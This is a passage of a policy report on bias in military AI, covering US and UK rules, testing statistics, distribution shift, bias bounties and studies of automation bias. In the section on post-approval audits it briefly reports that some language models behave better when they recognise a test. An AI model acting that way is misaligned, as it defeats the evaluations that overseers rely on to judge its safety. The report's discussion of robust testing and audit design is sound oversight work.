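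Other clauses do more to expose bias, though they don't use the word. Data sources must be transparent to the relevant staff and open to audit. Testing must be realistic and allow for enemies who adapt. Before a system is fielded, reviewers must verify that someone will monitor changes in its operating environment and input data. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that the testing rules also apply to semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets an operator has selected.

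The senior review covers fewer systems. Three top officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before fielding. The review exempts semi-autonomous weapons, along with some supervised systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles by attacking equipment rather than people.

An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, targets or operating environment change so much that the old approval no longer covers them. This is a sensible safeguard against distribution shift. If an autonomous weapon had relied on one of Maven's early detectors, moving it from Afghanistan to the Philippines could have triggered a review, but only if someone recognised that the move to jungle was a substantial change.

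The deputy secretary can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The waiver clause does not cover the directive's separate section on testing, so the directive would still formally require testing even for a weapon rushed into use.

Breaking Defense reported that the 2023 revision expanded the original policy from 15 pages to 24 without imposing any major new limits on developing autonomous weapons. The additions included the ethical principles, and a flowchart and a working group to guide officials through the process. The bias clause was one of the additions, but it reads as an instruction to designers and is unlikely to stop a weapon.

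### Software that only recommends

The directive covers only weapon systems. It applies to a program that recognises trucks when the program steers a missile or selects targets aboard an armed drone, but probably not when the same program, trained on the same pictures, runs on an analyst's computer and sends suggestions to a targeting team.

One reason for the exclusion is that a person stands between the software's recommendation and the attack. That safeguard is weak if staff trust the software too much, as some at Central Command reportedly did with Maven.

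The directive's purpose also fits decision support poorly. It aims to reduce the risk of "unintended engagements", chiefly the use of force against people or objects that commanders did not intend to target. The officers who approved the strike on the school in Minab intended to hit that building but were apparently wrong about what it was. A biased recommendation can do similar damage, even if the weapon works exactly as designed, because it affects what a commander intends to target.

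CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating the software that links sensors, decisions and weapons as a weapon system in its own right. That would close much of the gap, but officials would have to decide where the system ends. A map, a translation program and a target-ranking model may all contribute to one strike, and a full senior review of every update to each would be impractical. Officials could instead review only the programs that nominate or rank targets, or estimate civilian harm.

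### Does the directive still stand?

The 2023 wording of the clause on unintended bias may change. On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 by 3 September and to review it every year. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* described the once-obscure directive as central to an argument over whether the government has adequate safeguards for using AI to drop bombs.

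The memorandum uses "bias" differently from the directive. It forbids national security agencies from developing or using AI to "embed ideological bias", and it does not mention unintended bias. A new directive that copied only the memorandum's wording would not address a detector that misses people in wheelchairs, because that failure is not ideological.

Two other parts of the memorandum could help reviewers find such a fault. It applies to all AI that national security agencies adopt, including decision support, and it requires testing and evaluation. It also defines robustness as maintaining performance in varied circumstances, including some outside the intended operating conditions. An agency that applied this definition would have to test a detector in places unlike those in its training data. The memorandum gave defence and intelligence officials 120 days to submit standard testing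 methods but does not require them to publish the methods.

Critics doubt that the agencies will police themselves. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from the civil-liberties group EPIC, says the memorandum pays "lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy. CFR's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* says it makes the military chain of command, rather than outside regulators, accountable for AI. Commanders know more than a regulator about how their units use a system, but they also want the system in service.

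In October 2026, Congress's watchdog, the Government Accountability Office, published a survey that gives some evidence of how the Pentagon applies its existing principles. The survey covered officials on ten military AI projects, including tools that identify targets. According to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), four of the ten officials said their project's requirements were not aligned with the department's tenets of responsible AI, which grew out of its ethical principles. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system once it was in use.

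Ten projects out of more than 300 are too few to show how common these gaps are, and some were at an early stage. The answers also concern responsible AI in general rather than bias. The staffing shortage is more worrying. The division that helps teach the department about the tenets was authorised to hire ten people in 2023 but had filled only three of the posts by February 2026. The Pentagon agreed to address the shortage but had not done so by 22 October.

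### Britain's broader rule

The British Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, applies to AI systems whether or not they are weapons. Its "bias and harm mitigation" principle requires the people responsible for a system to work to reduce the risk of unexpected or unintended biases, both when they introduce it and when it later learns, changes or moves to a new use.

In November 2024, the ministry issued JSP 936, a directive that turns the policy's principles into instructions for defence staff. It covers AI across defence, so it applies to programs that recommend targets. The principle's reference to later changes is also useful, because a model that was fair to one population may not be fair to the next. But like the American clause, the principle sets no limit on differences in errors.

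### Bias in the Geneva talks

States have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than a decade under a UN treaty, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. In March 2024, Austria, Belgium, Canada, Costa Rica, Germany, Ireland, Mexico, Panama and Uruguay submitted a working paper on bias because they were concerned that systems built on data reproduce existing inequalities. Ireland has gone further and asked that any future rules include "positive obligations and commitments" on bias.

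SIPRI reported in 2025 that states were raising bias more often but seldom discussed it in depth, and that the outcome documents of their meetings did not reflect it. One difficulty is that states disagree about whether bias is always a fault. For example, nobody at the Geneva talks is trying to ban an autonomous weapon from being deliberately biased towards the one type of enemy tank it is designed to attack.

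The American directive avoids this problem by adding the word "unintended", but the word is ambiguous. Developers might deliberately use "man of fighting age" as a proxy for "fighter", intending the system to favour men as targets but not to flag farmers. The rule covers this system if "unintended" describes the resulting errors, but not if it describes the choice of proxy.

A rule against unfair bias, whether intended or not, would cover the proxy more clearly. States would then have to agree on what "unfair" means, which may be harder than agreeing on what "unintended" means. SIPRI's definition requires bias to be unintentional as well as systemic and unfair, so it has the same ambiguity.

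Limits on use could avoid some of this argument, because a negotiator could support them without accepting any particular definition of bias. Most of the experts SIPRI consulted would keep autonomous weapons out of populated areas. Most also thought it important to restrict the weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as weapons stores, rather than people. However, these limits would not apply to decision-support software, which is where armed forces already use AI most widely.

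### The case for reviewing faster

While diplomats debate new limits, the Pentagon has been trying to shorten its own procedures. The Department of War strategy of January 2026, which also ordered the benchmarks for "model objectivity", has three provisions that affect reviews:

- The department must be able to deploy the latest AI models within 30 days of their public release. This is to be a primary criterion when it buys models.
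- Officials must eliminate "blockers" in a list of areas that includes data sharing, contracting, and testing and certification.
- A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" can waive requirements that are not set by statute.

The wording on blockers could mean removing whatever delays testing, such as a shortage of test ranges, or it could mean that testing is itself an obstacle. The sentence ends by referring to "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which supports the second reading. Officials could use the wording to justify either faster tests or fewer of them.

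It is also unclear how far the board's power reaches. The board could apparently waive the requirements of Directive 3000.09, since the directive is a Pentagon policy rather than a statute, but the directive reserves waivers of the senior review for the deputy secretary. The under secretary for research and engineering, who sets up the board to remove barriers, is also one of the three officials who must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development.

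Hegseth argues for speed on the grounds that military AI is a race in which "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", but the strategy doesn't estimate either risk. "Alignment" here means how well an AI system does what people intend. The strategy also says that new models are more capable and robust than old ones, and that soldiers' feedback should lead to improvements within days.

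The argument is strong for some kinds of bias, because a military gains more from correcting a skew quickly than from only documenting it. If Maven's retrained detectors for Ukraine had needed six months of approval, soldiers would have had to use the worse ones for six more months. Directive 3000.09 itself requires tests to confirm that a weapon's algorithms can be rapidly reprogrammed on new data.

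But the 30-day target is for new general-purpose models, not for detectors retrained to fix a known fault. A new language model may be better on average and still have a skew that its predecessor lacked. Suppose a company releases a model every three months and a thorough test takes ten weeks from the release date. If the Pentagon deploys the model on day 30, staff will use it for 40 days before the results arrive. The next model will come out about three weeks later, and the testers must start again.

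Companies could reduce the delay by giving the Pentagon models before their release, and testers could automate the parts of a test that do not change. The Pentagon could also use a new model for office work but not for targeting until the test is finished. These measures would keep much of the benefit of speed. The strategy does not rule them out, but it measures success by how quickly and widely the department uses AI and by its effect on missions, so a programme manager has little reason to wait.

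People who check individual targets face a similar problem. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reported that critics at a September hearing in Washington warned that AI targeting may outpace people's ability to verify its output. Faster review before fielding might be acceptable if careful checks followed in use. It is riskier when those checks are also getting faster and there have been cuts to the staff who specialise in protecting civilians.

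### What Congress can fix in law

The board can waive only non-statutory rules, so it cannot waive safeguards that Congress has put into law. For example, the defence act for fiscal 2026 required the Pentagon to form a team to develop a common framework for assessing its AI models. But the review process in Directive 3000.09 was still department policy, not law, when senators began work on the following year's act.

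In June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence act for fiscal 2027 that would write the directive's review process into law. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the draft would also set testing criteria and require systems to record the data and logic behind their choice of targets. The Pentagon would have to keep a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

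The records and the repository could do more to uncover bias than another general principle. One wrongly flagged truck looks like an accident, but twenty from the same district suggest bias. This would work only if staff recognised and reported the errors, including those in strikes the military first counted as successes.

The draft assigns much of the work to the Pentagon's operational testing office, which would have to ensure that systems work as expected in realistic conditions. The Pentagon's budget request for the same year proposed cutting that office's funding by two-thirds. The House committee's version of the act is less demanding. It would require the Pentagon to update its directive with many of the same issues in mind, but would leave more of the details to the department.

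## What would a review have to test to find bias from data?

Existing rules mostly leave reviewers to choose their own tests. Bias can enter through the training data, a misleading test or the data a finished system receives, and no single check covers all three. A sensible review would start with the records of how people collected and labelled the data, because they show how much to trust the later tests.

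### Records of the data

A reviewer needs to know who collected the examples, when, where and with which sensor, and what definition the labellers used. Some faults show up only in this information, such as the loose definition of "Hamas operative" that one source said Lavender's team used.

Records can also show what kept some cases out of the data, as with the jailed defendants in the bail example. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) point out in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* that nobody can detect the resulting errors from the data without knowing what kept those cases out.

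A review also has to look at the examples themselves. In *SULAND_v2*, Lekhak, Pulakurthi and colleagues (2026) checked each of the 33,771 images in a public collection used to train and test landmine detectors. In the training set alone, they added 3,134 missing labels and removed 1,930 wrong ones. Some labels marked a tag or marker on the ground instead of the mine, and a detector trained on enough of those could learn to find markers.

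The main training and test images came from Italy, and a separate test set came from the United States. In the American set, the codes for the two types of mine were swapped. Correcting the codes, with no other change, raised the average score of one family of detectors on that set by about 25 points out of 100. A reviewer who trusted the original codes would have blamed the detectors for an error in the test data.

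Checking records and labels may not reveal accidental cues, such as the ground in the MSTAR radar pictures. Shaya notes that the collection details that might explain that cue are not public.

### Errors by group, place and sensor

A review would next have to count false positives and false negatives separately for each group of people, each place and each sensor. *Transferability and operational reliability of a Prithvi crop classification foundation model* (2026) shows why one overall score is not enough. The model identifies crops in satellite images, and its developers had tuned it on data from the United States. Its average accuracy was 65% there, 55% in South America, 46% in Canada and 40% in Europe.

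A regional average can hide large differences between sites. The model scored 84% at its best American site and 24% at Ravenna, in Italy. Each region had its own reference map, so some of the differences may come from the labels rather than the model.

Similarly, a review needs separate counts for each sensor, because two sensors can record different brightness values for the same patch of ground. In *First On-Orbit Demonstration of a Geospatial Foundation Model* (2025), a model tuned on images from the Sentinel-2 satellites lost a lot of accuracy on images from another satellite, Kanyini, especially when detecting clouds.

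Unequal error rates do not always mean that a model handles two groups differently. Suppose a detector misses 10% of vehicles in the open and 50% of those under trees, in both district A and district B. If 10% of the vehicles in A and 60% of those in B are under trees, it will miss 14% of all vehicles in A and 34% in B. Pfohl and colleagues recommend adding comparisons that control for such differences, which here means comparing vehicles with the same cover. That would show that the gap comes from the trees and not something else about B, though a commander in B would still have a detector that misses about a third of the vehicles.

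### How many cases are enough?

Error rates for small groups are often too uncertain to support a decision. Suppose a model makes no mistakes on 50 test cases from some subgroup. If its true error rate were p, the chance of such a clean result would be (1 − p)⁵⁰. At 95% confidence, the test rules out any p that would make this chance less than 5%. For n error-free cases, the highest error rate that remains possible is

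1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

Statisticians call the approximation the rule of three.

| Error-free cases | Highest error rate still possible |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 50 | 6% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A model that answers 50 cases perfectly could therefore still have an error rate of nearly 6%. Ruling out an error rate of 1% takes about 300 cases if the model makes no mistakes, and about 470 if it makes one. The calculation also assumes that the cases are independent. A reviewer learns much less from 300 frames of the same truck in one drone video than from 300 different trucks.

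A randomly drawn test must be much larger if it has to cover a rare group. deVadoss (2026), in *Conformance as a Distribution*, points out that if a group makes up 1% of the cases, the test must be 100 times as large as the sample needed from that group, so getting 300 cases would take a test of about 30,000. A reviewer can avoid most of this extra testing by deliberately seeking out members of the group, but only if someone has recorded who belongs to it.

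A model can meet a limit on its overall error rate and still be biased. Suppose the limit is 5%, and a model errs on half of the cases from one small group but only 2% of the rest. Its overall error rate stays within the limit as long as the group makes up less than about 6% of the test.

Showing that two groups have different error rates usually takes even more data. In simulations for *KAISEN* (2026), a system for auditing medical prediction models, a test detected a true gap of five percentage points 73% of the time with 8,000 patients in each group, but only 9% of the time with 500. None of the 78 subgroups in KAISEN's own data had 8,000 patients. The median subgroup had 308 and the smallest had 30.

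"No significant difference" may therefore mean only that the test was too small. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) recommends treating a subgroup with too few cases as unresolved instead of fair. A reviewer could then collect more cases, pool similar groups or set a limit on use that does not depend on statistical proof. The reviewer could also look at other evidence, such as which features the model uses. For example, a reviewer who finds that a model treats prepaid phone cards as a sign of hostility can identify the problem without a sample of 300 migrant workers.

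### Why the test data must come from somewhere else

A large test can still mislead if its examples come from the same source as the training data. After the MSTAR experiments, Shaya used ATRNet-STAR, a newer collection of radar pictures of 40 types of civilian vehicle. The network learned from pictures taken in two simple settings, sandstone and bare soil. Shaya then compared its accuracy on new pictures from those settings with its accuracy on pictures from a factory, a city and a wood.

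| What the network saw | Familiar settings | New settings |
|---|---|---|
| The complete picture | 96.8% | 22.8% |
| Only the background | 75.6% | 6.9% |
| Only the area around the vehicle | 94.7% | 30.8% |

Random guessing would get 2.5% right. A reviewer with test pictures only from the familiar settings would have approved a network that got more than three quarters of vehicles wrong in new settings. The background helped in the familiar settings because the same ground patterns appeared in the training and test pictures. In the new settings it misled the network, and hiding it raised accuracy by eight percentage points. The network still got most vehicles wrong with the background hidden, so the background explains only part of the failure.

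The same-source test also can't show which of two models relies more on the background. A second network, first trained on about 180,000 other radar images, matched the first on the complete MSTAR images, at 99.1%. With the vehicle blanked out, the second network scored 79% and the first scored 73%. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) argues more generally that tests on same-source data cannot distinguish a model that learned the intended task from one that learned a shortcut.

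Testing with the background or the vehicle hidden takes only two more training runs. It suits a reviewer who cannot get pictures from a new place, although it reveals a shortcut only if the reviewer thought to hide it.

Independent pictures also need independent labels, or the test will count the original labellers' errors as correct, as in the earlier example of biased labels. A second team should label the pictures using the intended definition, without seeing the model's answers. This mostly takes time and skill for vehicles, but it may be impossible for suspected fighters.

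### Testing under changed conditions

Reviewers can vary test conditions one at a time, even though they cannot collect data from every place where a system might go. Shaya tested networks on radar pictures taken from unfamiliar angles. Average accuracy was 57% when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45 degrees. The same approach could have helped explain why the Air Force's missile detector failed.

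Tests under changed conditions can also reverse the choice between two products. Of the 35 detectors that Lekhak and colleagues compared, YOLOv12-Small did best on the corrected landmine images from Italy, but RF-DETR-Large did best on the American images. Similarly, *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found that satellite-image models with almost the same performance on clean images got worse by different amounts when the researchers simulated problems with the atmosphere or the sensor.

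A reviewer can also change an input in a way that should not affect the answer and see whether the answer changes. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) describes this as one kind of stress test. The change might be a little visual noise for a detector, or a different country name for a language model that gives military advice.

These tests miss the conditions that nobody thinks to try. Maven's developers could have tested it in snow before the war in Ukraine, but tanks with their turrets blown off would have been harder to foresee.

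### Checking the database behind the model

None of these tests would have caught the old entry for the school in Minab, because they examine a model and the fault was in the operational data. A reviewer would have to ask when someone last verified each entry, which other databases feed into the target list, and whether a correction in one reaches the others. The reviewer could test this by entering a harmless correction in a tool that analysts use and checking whether it appears on the target list.

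Random checks of entries also require large samples. If one entry in 500 is out of date, a random sample of 300 has a 55% chance of containing no outdated entries. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, the reviewer would have to check about 1,500. Starting with old entries and with buildings that a current map shows as a school or hospital would be more efficient, but it would still miss places that are not on the map.

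### After approval

A model that passed every test can become less accurate when the enemy repaints its trucks or the season changes. Software can detect such changes by comparing incoming images with the training data. This gives early warning but does not show whether accuracy has fallen, so someone still has to check a sample of the model's answers. *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (2026) tested a medical model at two new sites. The images at both looked very different from those at the original site, but the model performed much worse at only one.

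deVadoss suggests choosing that sample at random from real cases. The auditor fixes the selection in advance and reveals it only after the system has given its answers. This prevents the system from behaving better when it recognises a test, as some language models do. The method works only if someone can later establish the right answers.

According to deVadoss, approval should expire and should cover only the exact version that the auditor tested, including its prompts, tools and settings, so each update needs a new test. But every new test is another chance for a bad model to pass. If a supplier keeps submitting versions whose error rate is right at the limit, a test at 95% confidence can pass each one up to 5% of the time. After 14 versions, the chance that at least one has passed can be about even.

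A reviewer can prevent this by making each test stricter than the one before. If the reviewer halves the permitted chance of a wrong approval with each test, the tenth test needs about 990 error-free cases to rule out a 1% error rate, instead of 300. That is hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's aim of fielding new models within 30 days of release.

### What the Pentagon has tried

In 2024, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office ran a "bias bounty", modeled on the rewards software companies pay outsiders for finding security flaws. According to Nextgov's *Pentagon’s new bug bounty seeks to find bias in AI systems* (2024), the contest ran from 29 January to 27 February and offered $24,000 for examples of bias in an open-source chatbot, and the office said a second contest would follow. Only bias involving legally protected groups counted, so the contest would not have covered a model that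 gave worse advice about one type of terrain.

*Hacking AI Bias while Hacking Human Bias* is the contest winner's first-hand account. The first 35 people to submit five valid findings qualified for the final round, and the winner submitted 150 in total. The chatbot regularly preferred proposals from companies led by men with English names. It also tended to pick young men for a medical research project, even when the instructions asked for a diverse group.

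According to the contest's winner, who writes as securingdev, the judges had no agreed categories of bias and no clear guidelines. They dismissed some findings because the chatbot had used a word such as "might" or "likely", and rejected others without explanation. The winner adds that this was the first contest of its kind and that the organisers were willing to hear the complaints afterwards.

The office followed this with a larger exercise on military medicine. DefenseScoop's *Via genAI pilot, CDAO exposes ‘biases that could impact the military’s healthcare’* (2025) reports that more than 200 clinicians and health analysts tested three language models on fictional cases, asking them to summarise patients' notes and give medical advice. The participants recorded more than 800 possible vulnerabilities and biases. Officials said some of the biases related to demographics, but gave few details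 and did not name the models. They promised test data sets for judging future products, and a guide for other parts of the department to run similar exercises.

Both exercises are good ways to find faults that officials had not thought of, but neither seems to have produced a published error rate. Without the total number of answers examined, a reader can't tell whether the 800 findings reflect badly biased models or a thorough search by 200 people. A reviewer could use the findings to write one set of questions, put it to every model, and count the errors.

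Continuous benchmarking would provide such counts. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* proposes that the Pentagon run standard tests before it awards a contract and repeat them after it fields a system. The tests would differ by regional command and would also cover people and software working together. The Pentagon has had a pilot project with Scale AI since 2024, but the proposal calls for officials, not suppliers, to lead the testing. It acknowledges that there is no consensus on how often to retest. Regular tests by region could have shown early on that Maven did worse in the Philippines than in Afghanistan, if the questions had changed often enough to stop suppliers from training for them.

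### More representative data, and its cost in privacy

If a review finds bias, adding more representative data works best when the fault is a shortage of examples and the new ones closely match the conditions of use. More variety does not always help. When Shaya trained a network only on pictures taken at 30 degrees, it identified 71% of the vehicles at 45 degrees. When Shaya replaced half of those training pictures with ones taken at 15 degrees, accuracy fell to 64%.

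Filling only part of a gap in the training data can reduce accuracy on the types left out. In another experiment, Shaya trained networks on pictures taken at 15 degrees and tested them on pictures taken at 60 degrees. They identified 22% of the vehicles. Shaya then replaced half of the training pictures of 30 vehicle types with pictures taken at 60 degrees and left the other ten types unchanged. Accuracy on those ten fell to 9%, and the networks mistook nearly 90% of the pictures of them for one of the 30 types. A military that added snow pictures of tanks but not of civilian trucks could create the same kind of error. The new test should therefore include the types that received no new examples.

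Filling gaps in data about people can mean more surveillance, as Bruun and Bo acknowledge. To rule out a 1% error rate in each of 20 groups, a reviewer would need records on about 6,000 civilians, including each person's ethnicity, disability or other relevant trait. Training would probably require many more records. The military could later use them to choose targets, and an enemy could steal them.

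This is a serious objection, but refusing to collect any data leaves the same civilians exposed to errors that nobody has measured. Paid volunteers could supply some of the test data, although they may not behave as people do in a war. An independent body could hold the records, use them only for testing and delete them afterwards. The objection is much weaker for pictures of missile launchers.

### Reweighting and narrower use

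Reweighting avoids new surveillance because it uses only examples developers already have. In the earlier example of two districts, doubling the weight of district B's images would be enough for training to select the rule that errs on 5% of images in each district. Errors in B would fall from 40% to 5%, but errors in A would rise from 2% to 5%. Reweighting cannot supply examples that nobody collected, and if the labels in B are wrong, it gives those labels more influence.

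Narrower use leaves the model unchanged but avoids using it in conditions where it performs badly. Shaya proposes a rule for radar systems, where the angle of each picture is usually known. If the nearest reference picture of a candidate vehicle was taken from a very different angle, the software should pass the case to an analyst. This doesn't require a better network or new data, but it makes the system less useful, and it works only when someone can tell that the conditions have changed.

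Most of SIPRI's experts supported limits on autonomous weapons, which are a stricter version of this remedy. Bruun and Bo favour such limits because users may be unable to check a weapon's choices after activating it. Keeping the weapons away from civilians also removes most of the need to collect data about those civilians.

### Can people catch the errors?

The usual safeguard for decision-support software is a person who checks each recommendation. This fails if the person has automation bias, a tendency to accept a machine's answer without enough checking. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public in nine countries, all of whom were 25 or younger and had attended university.

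In each of ten rounds, participants had seven or ten seconds to decide, based on an aircraft's wings and tail, whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was sometimes wrong. The main analysis covers AI advice in the five easier rounds, in which participants could check the right answer themselves.

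| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds analysed | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Did not switch when the AI was right | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Estimated chance of following the AI when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The second and third rows are shares of all rounds, whether the AI was right or wrong. The last row counts only rounds with wrong advice and adjusts for age, sex, skill at the task and attitudes to AI, so it is the better measure of automation bias. On that measure, the cadets were less than half as likely as the public to follow wrong advice.

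Kahn and colleagues interpret the third row as a sign that both groups often rejected good advice. They describe the analysis as covering rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant, but it appears to cover other rounds too. The cadets played 1,180 easier rounds, and the AI gave advice in about 44% of rounds, or roughly 520, so the 516 rounds analysed must be nearly all the easier rounds with advice. They probably include many in which a cadet already had the right answer and had no reason to switch, so the figure is weak evidence of distrust of AI.

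The result on automation bias is encouraging, but it does not show that military training caused the difference between the cadets and the public. The researchers surveyed the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, by which time AI was more familiar. The cadets were also much better at the task. They were right 77% of the time in the practice rounds, compared with 52% for the public, which is barely better than guessing. The difference in automation bias remained after the researchers adjusted for this.

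Independent judgment was also easier in the experiment than in many military settings. Participants made their own decision before they saw the advice, whereas an analyst with a ranked list of targets sees the software's answer first. The experiment also did not test what happens when software fails to raise an alarm, so it gives no evidence on whether people would notice a family that the software had missed.

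It also found that cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when they read that the adviser had been through extensive testing and training, and in 4.6% when they read that this was still under way. Trusting a well-tested adviser more is sensible if the tests were good. But if the test pictures came from the same source as the training data, the same habit would lead people to trust a biased system, which makes the earlier checks more important.

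### When to refuse and when to restrict

A restriction makes sense when the fault occurs under conditions that staff or software can recognise at the time. A detector that fails only at steep angles could switch itself off at those angles. Commanders could limit one that does badly in jungle to desert use until developers retrain it and reviewers retest it. But an instruction to avoid areas with many migrant workers would do little good if the officers using the software do not know where they live.

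It is better to reject a system when it makes too many errors in the conditions it is meant for, or when nobody can measure those errors. Errors will often be impossible to measure in software that scores people as likely fighters, because the available labels mostly record whom the military already suspected. If a supplier won't share its training data, reviewers may still be able to approve the product if they can test it thoroughly on their own data. If they can't, they have no basis for approval.

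The hardest cases involve groups too small to test. Whether a system is acceptable without that test should depend on what happens after a mistake. A program that suggests buildings for analysts to investigate might be acceptable even if its error rate for one type of building is unknown, as long as the analysts have the time and evidence to check each one. An autonomous weapon that attacks people would not be acceptable with an unknown error rate for one group, because nobody would have a chance to correct its mistakes. A military that used it anyway would find it hard to argue that it had taken all feasible precautions.

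Refusal can also lead to deaths if the alternative is exhausted staff who make more mistakes than the software. deVadoss warns against judging a system only by its own failures and ignoring the harm done by whatever replaces it. A reviewer should therefore test staff without the software on the same cases. The comparison should include the number of strikes as well as the error rate. A system that makes half as many mistakes per target but leads to four times as many strikes doubles the number of mistaken strikes.
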